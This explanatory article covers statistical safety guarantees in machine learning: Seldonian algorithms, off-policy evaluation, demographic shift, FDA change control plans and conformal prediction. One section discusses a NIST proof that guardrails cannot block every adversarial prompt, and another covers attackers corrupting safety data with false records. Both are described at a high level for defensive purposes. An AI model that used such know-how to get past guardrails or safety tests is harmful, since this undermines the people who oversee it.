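| 1,000 | 20 | 5.9% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| 2,000 | 40 | 4.7% | 2.5% | 2.6% |

To constrain the gap between two groups in their regression algorithms, Thomas and colleagues pair each person in one group with someone in the other and average the differences. Because the gap could go either way, they compute one bound for each direction and give each bound half of δ. For a lender comparing approvals, each difference lies between −1 and 1, so b = 2, and 1,000 pairs give a Hoeffding margin of 8.6 percentage points at δ = 0.05. A lender with 9,000 men and 1,000 women in its safety data still has only 1,000 pairs, so the other 8,000 men don't tighten the bound. For a ratio of approval rates, the researchers bound each group's rate separately and combine the two intervals.

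### Why the failure probability is at most δ

The proof treats the candidate data as fixed. This also fixes the candidate model, because the algorithm chose it without using the safety data.

If that model meets the constraint, the algorithm can't fail, whether it returns the model or refuses it. If the model breaks the constraint, the true value of g is above zero, and the algorithm returns the model only if the upper bound is zero or less. The bound would then be below the true value, which happens with probability at most δ over random draws of the safety data.

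So the chance of returning a bad model is at most δ for any candidate data the algorithm might have received. The average of that chance over all possible candidate data is therefore also at most δ.

The proof also requires a refusal to count as acceptable behaviour, so Thomas and colleagues define g to be zero or less for No Solution Found. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, reverses this inequality, which, taken literally, would make every refusal a violation.

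The guarantee depends only on the safety test, not on how the algorithm found the candidate, so it applies whether the model is a straight line or a deep neural network, and even if training goes badly. It requires safety cases that are independent of one another and come from the population the clinic will serve. It also requires a valid bound, and the t version is only approximately valid.

If a user sets several constraints, each has its own δ. With two constraints, each with a δ of 0.05, the chance that the returned model breaks at least one could be as high as 10%. A user who needs both to hold simultaneously with 95% confidence can set each δ to 0.025, or write a single g that is above zero whenever either constraint fails.

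### Trying again after a refusal

The proof covers only one test of one candidate. If the clinic's first model fails the safety test, the natural response is to change a setting, train another model and test that one. Suppose every new candidate is slightly over the limit and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing it. The probability that twenty tests on independent data pass at least one unsafe model is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The clinic would have a model that had passed at "95% confidence", and the final result would not show that nineteen other tests had been run.

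The 64% is a worst case. It assumes that no candidate is safe and that each test passes an unsafe candidate as often as δ permits. With Hoeffding's inequality in the tumour example, an unsafe classifier has almost no chance of passing any single test, so one is still unlikely to pass in twenty attempts. Repeated testing is riskier with the t version, because its real failure probability is close to δ or above it.

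Reusing the same safety data can increase the risk of accepting an unsafe model. Each refusal tells the developer something about those records, and a later candidate may pass because it happens to suit them. Thomas and colleagues show that if an algorithm can choose any model that appears safe on the data it is using from a set of N, its failure probability can be as high as Nδ, up to a maximum of 1. Someone who follows the toolkit tutorial's advice to adjust the training settings, then reruns the test on the same safety data, is making a second attempt, and the δ they report should account for it.

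The easiest remedy is to run all experiments on the candidate data. A developer can train thousands of models there, compare their predicted test results and discard most of the models without weakening the guarantee, as long as the safety data stay unseen until the final test.

If one test isn't enough, the developer can set the number of attempts beforehand and divide δ between them. For twenty attempts, each test uses 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, and the chance that any of them wrongly passes a model is at most 0.05. In Hoeffding's formula, going from 0.05 to 0.0025 only doubles ln(1/δ), so the clinic needs 3,329 safety cases instead of 1,665 to pass a model with a 2% miss rate. All twenty tests can use the same safety data if the developer either fixes the candidates in advance or stops at the first pass and, until then, learns only that each model was refused. A developer who saw the actual bounds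 could tailor the next model to the data.

A developer who doesn't know how many attempts there will be can use δ/2 for the first, δ/4 for the second, δ/8 for the third and so on. The total never exceeds δ, but the tenth attempt is tested at about 0.00005, which requires a lot of data. The developer has to divide δ even when collecting fresh safety data for every attempt, since the 64% figure already assumes fresh data.

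### Experiments with invented applicants and real grades

In the 2017 paper, Thomas and colleagues used invented job applicants so they would know the true answer. The applicants came from two groups of equal size, with average aptitudes of 1 and −1. Each applicant's résumé score was their aptitude plus random noise, and the model had to predict aptitude from the score alone.

The best-fitting line predicts two-thirds of the résumé score. On average, its predictions are a third of a point too low for the stronger group and a third of a point too high for the weaker group, so the gap in mean error is 0.67. The data were balanced and unbiased, and the model wasn't given anyone's group. The gap would be the same with unlimited data. It comes from minimising squared error, which pulls every prediction towards the middle.

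With τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the 2019 *Science* paper reports that the Hoeffding version needed data on about 300,000 applicants to return a model more than half the time, while the t version needed about 10,000. The Hoeffding version never returned a model that broke the constraint, and the t version did so less than 5% of the time. The 2017 paper gives 500,000 and 1,500 for what is nominally the same comparison, so these figures are best treated as rough magnitudes, but in both papers the stricter guarantee took far more data.

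In the experiment on the grades of 43,303 students in Brazil, Thomas and colleagues predicted each student's average over three semesters with a model trained on all the other students. The gap between men's and women's mean errors was 0.28 points against women for ordinary linear regression and 0.27 for both a neural network and a random forest. The basic constrained algorithm, with a tolerance of 0.05, had a gap of 0.03 points against men and slightly larger prediction errors overall. This algorithm was quasi-Seldonian because it used the t bound.

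The algorithm returned a model in all 43,303 runs, but any two of the training sets differed by a single student, so the runs were nearly the same experiment repeated. They show that the constraint was achievable on this data set, but they are very weak evidence of how often the algorithm would fail on a new one. A penalty with λ = 1 also did well here, with a gap of 0.04, but with λ = 0.1 the gap was 0.26.

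A second experiment on student grades in the *Science* paper tests δ more directly. The researchers drew 250 training sets at each of several sizes, trained classifiers to predict whether a student's average would reach 3.0, and checked each classifier on a larger set of other students. They repeated this for five definitions of fairness, including equal rates of positive predictions and equal error rates. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian classifiers stayed under the 5% failure limit for every definition and every size, but two established fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, did not.

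The comparison somewhat disadvantages those two methods because the researchers also scored them on fairness definitions they weren't built for. But even under their own definitions, both often returned unfair models when trained on small samples. The Seldonian classifiers avoided this partly by returning no model when data were scarce, and some of the models they returned were less accurate.

### Simulated insulin dosing

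People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals, and a *bolus calculator* tells them how much. The one in this experiment used a simple formula:

dose = (blood glucose − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR

Somebody has to tune CF and CR for each person. With CF = 36 and CR = 10, a person whose glucose is 180 mg/dL against a target of 108, and who is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate, would take 2 + 6 = 8 units of insulin. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which does damage over years, while too much can cause confusion, coma or death within hours.

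Thomas and colleagues ran the experiment on a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials for early testing. A simulated adult ate three meals a day of random sizes at random times, and the algorithm had to improve on the initial settings using data from the recorded days. Its objective penalised every departure from the target blood sugar, with low readings counting double. The constraint applied only to low readings and required that low blood sugar not become more prevalent. It mattered because an objective that combines both harms can improve even when low blood sugar increases, if high blood sugar falls enough.

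This algorithm started with a short list of candidate settings and, without splitting its data, estimated from the recorded days how each would have performed. It then tested them all on the same data with t bounds, dividing δ among the tests as a developer would for repeated attempts. It returned the candidate with the best predicted results among those that passed. This works only when the list is short, because every extra candidate makes the test stricter for all the others.

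Over 200 trials, the constrained algorithm never returned settings that made low blood sugar more common, unlike the penalty-based algorithm described earlier. One to five months of data were enough for it to find an improvement (three to six months in the 2017 version of the paper). With no failures in 200 trials, the exact binomial bound puts the true failure rate below 1.5% at 95% confidence, which is good evidence for this simulated patient. The researchers also report that the approach worked for all ten adults in the simulator.

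The method is harder to apply to real patients because the formula ignores insulin still active from earlier injections and a simulator can't reproduce everything that affects a person's blood sugar. The automated insulin systems that the researchers cite as clinical successes use other control methods.

### House prices, and who uses the method

Hoag and colleagues tested their toolkit's zip-code constraint on invented house sales, with house size as the only input. Below about 1,000 data points, the toolkit returned no model. Above that, its models never broke the constraint on new data, whereas ordinary linear regression always did. The constrained models had larger errors overall. The researchers chose the example to display these trade-offs, so the threshold of 1,000 is a poor guide to how much data real house prices would require. The amount needed depends heavily on the problem, and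 the t version needed 10,000 applicants in the earlier simulation.

None of these experiments was a commercial deployment. In 2019, Thomas called the framework "a tool for the machine learning researcher" and said he hoped others would build better algorithms with it. Researchers have since built such algorithms and adapted the approach to language models. When Hoag and colleagues described the toolkit, the only users they named were six groups of graduate students at their own university. The published evidence for the method comes from research, though a company could be using the method without saying so.

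## Updating a system in service when conditions change

Before a clinic releases a tumour classifier, it can run it on stored scans and count the misses. A lender considering a more generous approval rule can't always test it that way. If the harm is that people end up in financial difficulty, it depends partly on who gets a loan, and the old records show only what happened after the old decisions. The lender could run the new rule for a year and see, but by then any harm would be done. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates the result in advance from the old rule's records. ("Policy" is the field's word for a decision rule.)

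### Reweighting the old rule's records

Suppose the current rule approves a certain type of applicant at random with probability 0.2, and the proposed rule would approve the same type with probability 0.6. Approvals of these applicants would be three times as common under the new rule, so each one in the log gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. Refusals would be half as common, so each gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Statisticians call these ratios *importance weights*, and the method *importance sampling*.

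Say the log covers 1,000 of these applicants, and the lender knows who was in serious difficulty a year later:

| Logged decision | Applicants | In difficulty | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 200 | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Refused | 800 | 40 | 0.5 | 20 |

Under the old rule, 60 people in 1,000 had difficulty, or 6%. The weighted count is 80, so the estimate for the new rule is 8%. The weights work because each decision appears in the log with the probability the old rule gave it. That probability cancels the denominator of the ratio and leaves the new rule's probability. When applicants differ, the lender computes a separate weight for each one. The lender doesn't need a theory of how loans affect people's finances.

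The lender can then apply the same bounds as before to the weighted harms, but each harm now lies between 0 and 3 instead of 0 and 1. At δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding margin for 1,000 records is 11.6 percentage points, which gives an upper bound of 19.6%. If the lender's tolerance were 10%, the new rule would need about 33,700 records to pass, nine times as many as if the lender had tried it on real applicants. The *t* bound from the original 1,000 records is 10.2%, which narrowly fails.

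### When the bound becomes useless

If the old rule had approved these applicants only 1% of the time, each logged approval would have a weight of 60. Hoeffding's inequality would then require 400 times as much data, or about 13.5 million records. If the old rule never approved them, the log contains no approvals to reweight, and collecting more data under that rule would not help. This is a serious obstacle for a lender with a fixed credit-score cut-off, which approves everyone above it and nobody below it. To learn about people just below the cut-off, the lender has to approve some of them at random.

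The lender also has to record the probabilities when it makes the decisions. Suppose it didn't, and later guessed that the old rule approved 30% of these applicants when the true figure was 20%. The weights would be 2 and 0.57, and the estimated harm would fall from 8% to 6.3%. More data wouldn't correct this error. Loan officers who overrule the model cause a similar problem if their reasons aren't in the records.

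The problem is worse for long sequences of decisions, because the weight of a sequence is the product of the weights at each step. If the old rule approves with probability 0.2 at each of ten steps and the new rule with probability 0.6, the new rule would approve all ten about once in 165 sequences and the old rule about once in 10 million. A logged sequence of ten approvals would have a weight of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Nearly all the other sequences would have small weights, so the estimate would depend on whether the log included a few extremely rare records.

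### High-confidence policy improvement

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses these weights in a safety test. The user sets a failure probability δ and a minimum average performance for a policy. Like the Seldonian algorithms described earlier, the algorithm splits the logged sequences and tests a single candidate. Here, though, the candidate passes if a lower bound on its performance is at least the user's minimum.

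The researchers compared three bounds. The strictest caps very large weighted results. Capping can only lower the average, so the result is still a valid lower bound. The other two, the *t* bound and the bootstrap, need less data but are only approximately valid. The bootstrap resamples the data 2,000 times to estimate how much the average varies.

The paper notes that a few huge weights tend to make the *t* bound too cautious about performance. If the log contains none of the rare records with large weights, the average comes out too low. An upper bound on harm then makes the new rule look safer than it is. A lender using the *t* bound would therefore do better to put a lower bound on the number of people who avoided difficulty.

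One experiment used a standard test problem in which a policy learns to drive an underpowered car up a hill. The bootstrap version found improvements from as few as 50 sequences, while a basic version with the strictest bound found them from 900. With δ = 0.05, fewer than 0.6% of the policies the algorithms labeled safe in this problem were worse than the floor.

The digital-marketing experiment chose which advertisements to show each visitor to a web page, using data from a Fortune 20 company. Two of the researchers worked at Adobe, but they don't report running the system in a live product. They measured performance on 20,000 simulated sequences and averaged the results over ten trials. No trial produced a policy below the floor, but ten trials can't show much, because even a true failure rate of 25% would produce ten clean trials about 6% of the time. The experiment is better evidence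 of how much data is needed to improve a policy, since even the strictest bound led to improvements within about 3,000 sequences.

Thomas and colleagues also describe an incremental version, which puts each approved policy into use, collects records under it and looks for another improvement. This avoids some of the problems with large changes. A lender could raise the approval probability from 0.2 to 0.35 and later from 0.35 to 0.6, and no weight would exceed 1.75. But the lender would have to wait for outcomes after the first change, and each stage would need its own test and a share of δ.

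In their experiments, the researchers reused old test records at each stage. Those records had already influenced which policies the algorithm tried, so the strict guarantee holds only up to the first change. The researchers judged the resulting error small compared with the caution built into the strictest bound. A firm that wants the full guarantee has to discard the old test data after each change.

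### THEIA: constraints on what happens afterwards

*Beyond Prediction* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) applies importance weights to *repercussions*, the measurable outcomes that follow a prediction. Its algorithm, THEIA, looks for an accurate classifier whose average repercussions stay within a tolerance τ with confidence 1 − δ. Each person receives only one prediction, so there is no long product of weights. THEIA needs the old model's prediction probabilities, and the old model must have given every possible prediction a nonzero probability.

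In the first experiment, a classifier predicted whether young people leaving US foster care would have a full-time job. The records of the young people were real, but the researchers generated the repercussions by formula:

benefit = α × prediction + (1 − α) × random number

The repercussion is the negative of the benefit. The prediction is 1 for a job and 0 for none, and α sets how much it matters. The idea is that someone predicted to find work is more likely to receive financial aid. The random number averages 2 for one racial group and 1 for the other. The constraints required each group's average repercussion to be no worse than under the old model, with δ = 0.1 for each constraint.

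Under this formula, a model satisfies the constraints if it predicts a job for each group at least about as often as the old model did. THEIA had no access to the formula and had to work from the generated outcomes, so the experiment is a fair test of the statistics, but it isn't evidence of how predictions affect young people leaving foster care.

The second experiment used the financial records of 250,000 loan applicants and modelled how lending decisions affected younger and older clients. Weber and colleagues also changed the relationship between decisions and outcomes after the old model had collected its data. The proof doesn't cover such a change, so a success here shows only that the method tolerated this one.

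THEIA broke no constraint in 500 trials of either experiment. The exact binomial bound puts its failure rate below 0.6% at 95% confidence, compared with the 10% that δ allowed. The comparison methods, including Fairlearn and ordinary logistic regression, broke at least one constraint in most or all trials. But none of them had been designed to control repercussions, and the researchers acknowledge that no existing method does quite the same thing from logged data alone.

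In the foster-care experiment, THEIA was about 90% accurate with little data, slightly below the other methods, but it caught up as the data grew. The researchers had also required an accuracy of at least 75%. When predictions had little influence on the outcomes, THEIA's accuracy fell from 95% to 90% and it returned a model less often.

According to the main results, THEIA began to return models when given 3.1% of the foster-care data, and it returned one in 90% of trials when given 12.5%. A footnote gives lower minimums of about 1.5% for foster care and 0.1% for loans, so the minimum amount of data it needs is uncertain. A real firm would also have to wait to see the effects of its decisions. If the outcome is a client's savings after two years, the logged data will reflect the economy of two years ago.

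### When the population changes

Importance weights can also correct for a change in the mix of patients. Suppose a classifier misses 2% of malignant tumours in younger patients and 6% in older ones, and older patients supply 10% of the tumours in the safety data. The overall miss rate is 2.4%, below the clinic's 5% limit. If the clinic expects the older share to rise to half, it can give each older patient's record a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 and each younger patient's a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56, which raises the estimated miss rate to 4%. At an older share of 80%, the true miss rate would be 5.2%, which exceeds the limit.

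This kind of change, in which the mix of groups changes but the cases within each group stay the same, is called *demographic shift*. Giguere's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Practical Machine Learning* (2021), gives Seldonian algorithms for two versions of the problem. The user knows the future mix exactly in the first version but only a range in the second, where the algorithm has to satisfy the constraint for every mix within that range. If the clinic said that older patients would account for between 10% and 50% of tumours, its classifier would have to satisfy the constraint at 50%.

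Giguere tested the algorithms on student records, with constraints on fairness between the sexes and a change in the racial mix after training. After the change, the ordinary Seldonian algorithms returned unfair models too often, but the new algorithms stayed within δ, even when he chose the change to do as much damage as possible. The new algorithms generally needed more data and lost some accuracy. When fairness was defined as equal rates of positive predictions, the version with the *t* bound needed about as much data as the ordinary algorithm.

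Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, repeated the experiments on Shifty, a family of algorithms that came out of this work. Their results supported the fairness guarantee, but they couldn't confirm the claim that Shifty loses no accuracy when it has enough data. They reran the original code rather than writing their own, so a mistake in the code could have affected both sets of results.

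If the clinic buys a new scanner, the miss rate within each age group may change, and reweighting by age won't help. Giguere also covers more general shifts, for which the user assumes a limit on how much the population can change. Suppose the clinic assumes that no kind of case will become more than 1.5 times as common as it was. A miss is a kind of case, so a bound of 3% on the old miss rate becomes 4.5% on the new one. The clinic can't tell from its old data whether 1.5 is the right figure.

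### Corrupted records

Even if the population stays the same, some records may be wrong. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Ozisik and Thomas studied how much damage an attacker could do by adding false records to the safety data. They found that a single false record can break the safety guarantee of some algorithms.

The danger comes from large weights. Many practitioners divide each weight by the sum of all the weights, because this usually gives a steadier estimate. Suppose the log holds 1,000 sequences with a total weight of about 1,000, and an attacker adds one false sequence of ten approvals with a weight of 59,049 and a perfect outcome. That sequence accounts for 98% of the new total and makes a harmful policy appear almost perfect. If there were only one decision per person and the largest weight were 3, the false record would account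 for only 0.3% of the total.

Ozisik and Thomas analyse attackers because a method that survives deliberate attacks should also survive accidents. One of their examples is research on treating sepsis in intensive care, which drew on doctors' handwritten notes. They also point out that rare real events can look just like false ones, so a firm can't simply delete all surprising data.

They cap the weights so that a given number of false records can't raise the bound by more than a set amount. The user has to know the largest number of records that could be false, and lower caps cause more refusals. The correction is easier without importance weights. A clinic that counted 20 misses in 1,000 tumours, and believes that up to five of the others might be unrecorded misses, can run its test as if there had been 25.

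### Monitoring and retraining

Because a firm can't foresee every shift, it also needs to monitor the system in use. A lender can compare this month's incomes and ages with those in the safety data almost immediately, and it can measure the gap in approval rates once it has made its decisions. Other harms take longer to appear. A clinic may not learn that its classifier missed a tumour until the patient comes back with symptoms.

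Monitoring detects large failures much faster than small ones. Suppose the clinic sees 100 malignant tumours a month and can check every result. If the miss rate jumped to 15%, the clinic would usually have strong evidence within a month that the rate was above the 5% limit. If the rate rose to only 6%, the clinic would need about 1,300 tumours, or 13 months, for a 50% chance of showing at 95% confidence that it was above the limit. Testing the results repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm unless the clinic divides its error allowance among the tests.

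When monitoring finds a problem, the clinic can return to its fallback and retrain the model. The new model needs its own safety test on recent records, because the old safety data describe the old population.

This can require a lot of data. If the clinic wanted to retrain every month and keep the total failure probability for the year at 0.05, it would use δ = 0.05 / 12, or about 0.0042, for each test. To pass a model with a 2% miss rate under the 5% limit, it would need 3,045 fresh tumours per test with Hoeffding's inequality, or about 350 with the exact binomial bound, which is still more than three times its monthly supply. A clinic of this size would have to retrain less often or pool its data with other hospitals, whose patients might differ from its own.

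### Change control plans for medical devices

The maker of a medical device also needs legal permission to update it. In the United States, a significant change to a device's software normally requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which could take longer than the retraining. With a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer instead describes its planned changes in the original application, and the FDA authorises them along with the device, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains.

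According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the three parts of a plan describe the changes, set out how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their effects. The maker of the tumour classifier might plan to retrain it for new scanners. The maker could validate the new version with a Seldonian safety test that uses 1,000 fresh tumours from each new scanner, a 5% limit on the miss rate and a stated δ. Under the plan, the old version would stay in use if the new one failed.

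The FDA published its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance covers all three main routes to market and explains when a change still needs a new submission. A plan covers only the changes it describes, so if the manufacturer had planned only for new scanners, it couldn't use the plan to start detecting a different cancer.

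Congress authorised the plans in a 2022 statute, and the FDA's guidance describes how the agency intends to use that authority. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's standard caution that guidance documents don't create legally enforceable duties. An authorised plan allows an update to go ahead, but any statistical guarantee depends on the test that the manufacturer proposed and the FDA accepted.

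### What NIST's proof establishes

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof about guardrails, the rules and filters that AI systems such as chatbots use to block prompts asking for prohibited content. According to the announcement, no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, so developers should keep monitoring for new attacks and updating their defences.

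The proof is the work of Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist, and adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A manuscript version, Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, sets out the argument:

1. Choose a large number *n*. Only finitely many programs are *n* bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. A policy that blocks a prompt should also block longer versions with harmless words added, so it blocks infinitely many prompts. Some blocked prompt *x* must therefore need a program longer than *n* bits to produce it.
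2. Now write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it finds a proof that some prompt needs more than *n* bits, and then outputs that prompt.
3. This program is short, because writing down *n* takes few bits (20 for a million). If it ever succeeded, a program shorter than *n* bits would have produced a prompt that needs more than *n*. That is a contradiction, so no such proof exists, even though the statement is true of some prompts.

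The unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that can produce a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter will stop it. The policy already blocks the prompts in the argument, and the search program works only if it can list them. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow. A filter that rejects every prompt is a simple, though useless, counterexample. A filter can also block a prompt correctly without proving anything about program lengths.

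The manuscript extends the theorem to real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. In one case of that proof, the statement about program length is false. The manuscript counts the theorem as satisfied there because no checker can prove the statement, but failing to prove a false statement is not a limitation. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, found a wider problem of this kind. They accept that some theorems rule out 100% guarantees of security, but warn that others are too specific or rest on unstated assumptions that limit their use.

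The proof also doesn't address distribution shift in lending or medicine. It doesn't conflict with statistical guarantees, which allow for some failures. An attacker can still defeat a statistical guarantee, because it holds only if future inputs resemble the sample, and an attacker looks for inputs that don't.

The practical advice has better support from experience, since attackers keep finding prompts that get past existing filters. NIST recommends that developers search for new attacks before others find them, update the guardrails against each one, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. According to the announcement, this won't completely solve the problem. The aim is to make attacks require more resources than attackers have, and the proof includes no estimate of what that would take.

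## Setting a decision threshold with a guaranteed error rate

A clinic that buys a tumour classifier usually can't retrain it, but must decide when to act on its answer and when to ask a radiologist. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, sets a threshold for that decision with a guaranteed error rate. The clinic adds it to the model as a separate layer, and the guarantee holds regardless of the model's accuracy.

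### Ninety-nine scans and a 10% error target

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version. Suppose the clinic has 99 scans with confirmed diagnoses that the model never saw in training. These are its *calibration data*. Its tolerance τ is 10% (the literature usually writes this as α). The clinic takes three steps:

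1. For each calibration scan, it computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
2. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold. For n scans, the position is (n + 1)(1 − τ), rounded up.
3. For a new scan, it scores each possible diagnosis in the same way and keeps those that score no higher than the threshold.

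If the threshold turns out to be 0.7, the clinic keeps any diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%:

| Probability of malignant | Probability of benign | Diagnoses kept | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | Benign | Accept the answer |
| 45% | 55% | Both | Ask a radiologist |
| 85% | 15% | Malignant | Accept the answer |

With a threshold of 0.4, a diagnosis would need a probability of at least 60% to be kept. Neither diagnosis for the second scan would meet that requirement, so a radiologist would read that scan too.

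The guarantee is:

Pr(the correct diagnosis is in the set) ≥ 1 − τ

This probability is called *coverage*. The proof requires only that the data be *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of the 100 scans (the 99 and the new one) was equally likely. The new scan's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. The set contains the correct diagnosis if that score is among the 90 smallest, and the chance of this is 90/100, ignoring ties.

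Exchangeability requires only that every order of the records be equally likely, so it is a weaker condition than independent sampling from one population. If the clinic draws patients at random from a fixed list without replacement, the records are exchangeable but not independent, because each draw changes which patients remain. The records would no longer be exchangeable if the clinic started using a new scanner.

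The guarantee holds even for a useless model, but the model's sets are then uninformative. If a classifier produced its probabilities at random, about 80% of its sets would contain both diagnoses, and the radiologist would have to read nearly every case.

### Coverage at a single clinic

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new scans. If many clinics each calibrated the same model on its own 99 scans, their average coverage would be 90%, but each would have a 46% chance of being below 90% and a 6% chance of being below 85%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration examples, which typically puts coverage between 88% and 92%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that this dependence on large calibration sets or repeated recalibration is easy to overlook.

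Coverage can also be higher than the accuracy of the answers that the clinic accepts. Suppose the clinic defers the 200 of 1,000 cases whose sets contain both diagnoses and accepts the 800 whose sets contain one. A set with both diagnoses always includes the correct one, so at 90% coverage all 100 errors fall among the 800 accepted answers, an error rate of 12.5%. To control the error rate after deferral, the clinic needs a guarantee on that rate rather than on coverage.

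### Limits on missed tumours and other losses

*Conformal risk control* extends the method from coverage to other kinds of loss. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, prove this guarantee:

E[loss on the next case] ≤ τ

E is the average over both the calibration data and the next case. The clinic picks the least cautious setting that satisfies:

(total loss on the n calibration cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ τ

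The rule counts the next case as having the largest possible loss, B. For missed tumours, the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and the setting is the probability threshold above which the clinic flags a scan. With 1,000 malignant tumours for calibration and a 5% limit, the clinic can lower the threshold until the classifier misses at most 49, because (49 + 1)/1,001 is just under 5%.

The researchers tested the method on images of gut polyps, using 1,000 for calibration and a 10% limit on the average share of a polyp's pixels that the model missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so the share must have exceeded 10% in many splits. The choice of loss also matters, because an average of 10% could mean that the model misses a tenth of every polyp or all of one polyp in ten.

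*Learn then Test* gives the stronger kind of guarantee familiar from Seldonian algorithms. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, state it as:

Pr(R ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

R is the true average loss of the chosen setting, and the probability is over the calibration data. The clinic lists possible settings and, for each one, tests the hypothesis that its loss exceeds τ. It may then use any setting for which the test rejects this hypothesis, but there may be none.

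In the tumour example, a clinic using conformal risk control has a 48% chance of a true miss rate above 5%, though usually only slightly above. With Learn then Test at δ = 0.05, that chance is at most 5%, but the classifier can miss only 38 of the 1,000 calibration tumours instead of 49, so the clinic has to flag more healthy patients.

Testing many settings would normally require the clinic to divide δ among them. It can instead use the full δ for each test if it fixes the order in advance, starting with the most cautious setting, and stops at the first setting that fails. The clinic can accept an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test, which has at most a δ chance of happening.

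Learn then Test assumes independent data from one population. Conformal risk control makes the weaker assumption that the data are exchangeable, but it requires a loss that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. The number of missed tumours meets this condition, because flagging more scans can't create a miss. However, the error rate among accepted answers can rise with a stricter cut-off. If a classifier makes 10 errors in 100 answers and a stricter cut-off removes 20 correct answers, the rate rises from 10% to 12.5%. Basic conformal risk control can fail badly on such losses, while Learn then Test handles them. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends conformal risk control to these losses, provided that the chosen setting doesn't depend too much on any one record.

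One Learn then Test experiment set two limits at once for an image classifier, using 8,000 calibration images. The classifier could reject at most 5% of familiar images as unfamiliar, and its prediction sets had to contain the right label for at least 99% of the rest. Setting δ = 0.1 meant that the procedure could break a limit in at most 10% of trials, and it did so in 10%. The classifier also rejected more than 99% of 10,000 images from a different collection.

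### Coverage by group

A system with 90% coverage across a hospital's patients could have 95% coverage for four fifths of them and 70% for the rest, since 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90. Among 10,000 patients, the larger group would have 400 errors and the smaller group 600. More calibration data would not reduce this gap, because the guarantee applies only to the average.

Gaps like this occur in real data. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and Shi, 2026) reports 90% coverage overall in a set of intensive-care records, but 82% among patients with few missing measurements. One possible reason is that doctors order more tests for patients whose condition is harder to predict. In chest X-ray tests, *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* reports 90.0% coverage overall, but 84.2%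 for one diagnosis and 92.0% for the other.

The usual remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each group. Angelopoulos and Bates show that every group then gets the full guarantee. At 1,000 records per group, a hospital would need 5,000 patients to calibrate a group that makes up a fifth of the total, and 100,000 for a group that makes up 1%. Five age bands, two sexes and four ethnic groups combine into 40 groups, which need at least 40,000 records. If a group has fewer than nine records and the tolerance is 10%, its prediction sets must include every diagnosis, so all its patients go to a radiologist.

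You and colleagues find that separate thresholds give a tighter bound only when the groups differ enough to make up for having less data to set each threshold. The thresholds also don't correct for changes within a group from one hospital to another.

The clinic can calibrate by diagnosis in the same way, using malignant scans to set the threshold for "malignant" and benign scans to set the one for "benign". This matters when tumours are rare, because overall coverage, like overall accuracy, can then be high even when many tumours are missed. But if 1% of scans are malignant, the clinic would need about 100,000 scans to find 1,000 malignant ones.

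No method can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual patient without further assumptions. Guaranteeing coverage within smaller groups of patients comes closer to this, but it requires more data and usually leads to more deferrals.

### Tests on hospital records

Clinical studies have tested these methods mainly on stored records. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (June 2026) stated that risk models built on tables of patient data still made limited use of conformal prediction.

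Coverage is generally close to its target when the test records come from the same source as the calibration data. *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty* (2025) calibrated a multiple sclerosis model on 5,771 hospital visits by 720 patients, and its observed error rate was close to the target at every level tested. Each patient supplied about eight visits, which aren't independent, so the calibration sample is less informative than its size suggests. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, coverage was 94.2%, 89.7% and 79.7% against targets of 95%, 90% and 80%. Sampling variation could explain these small shortfalls.

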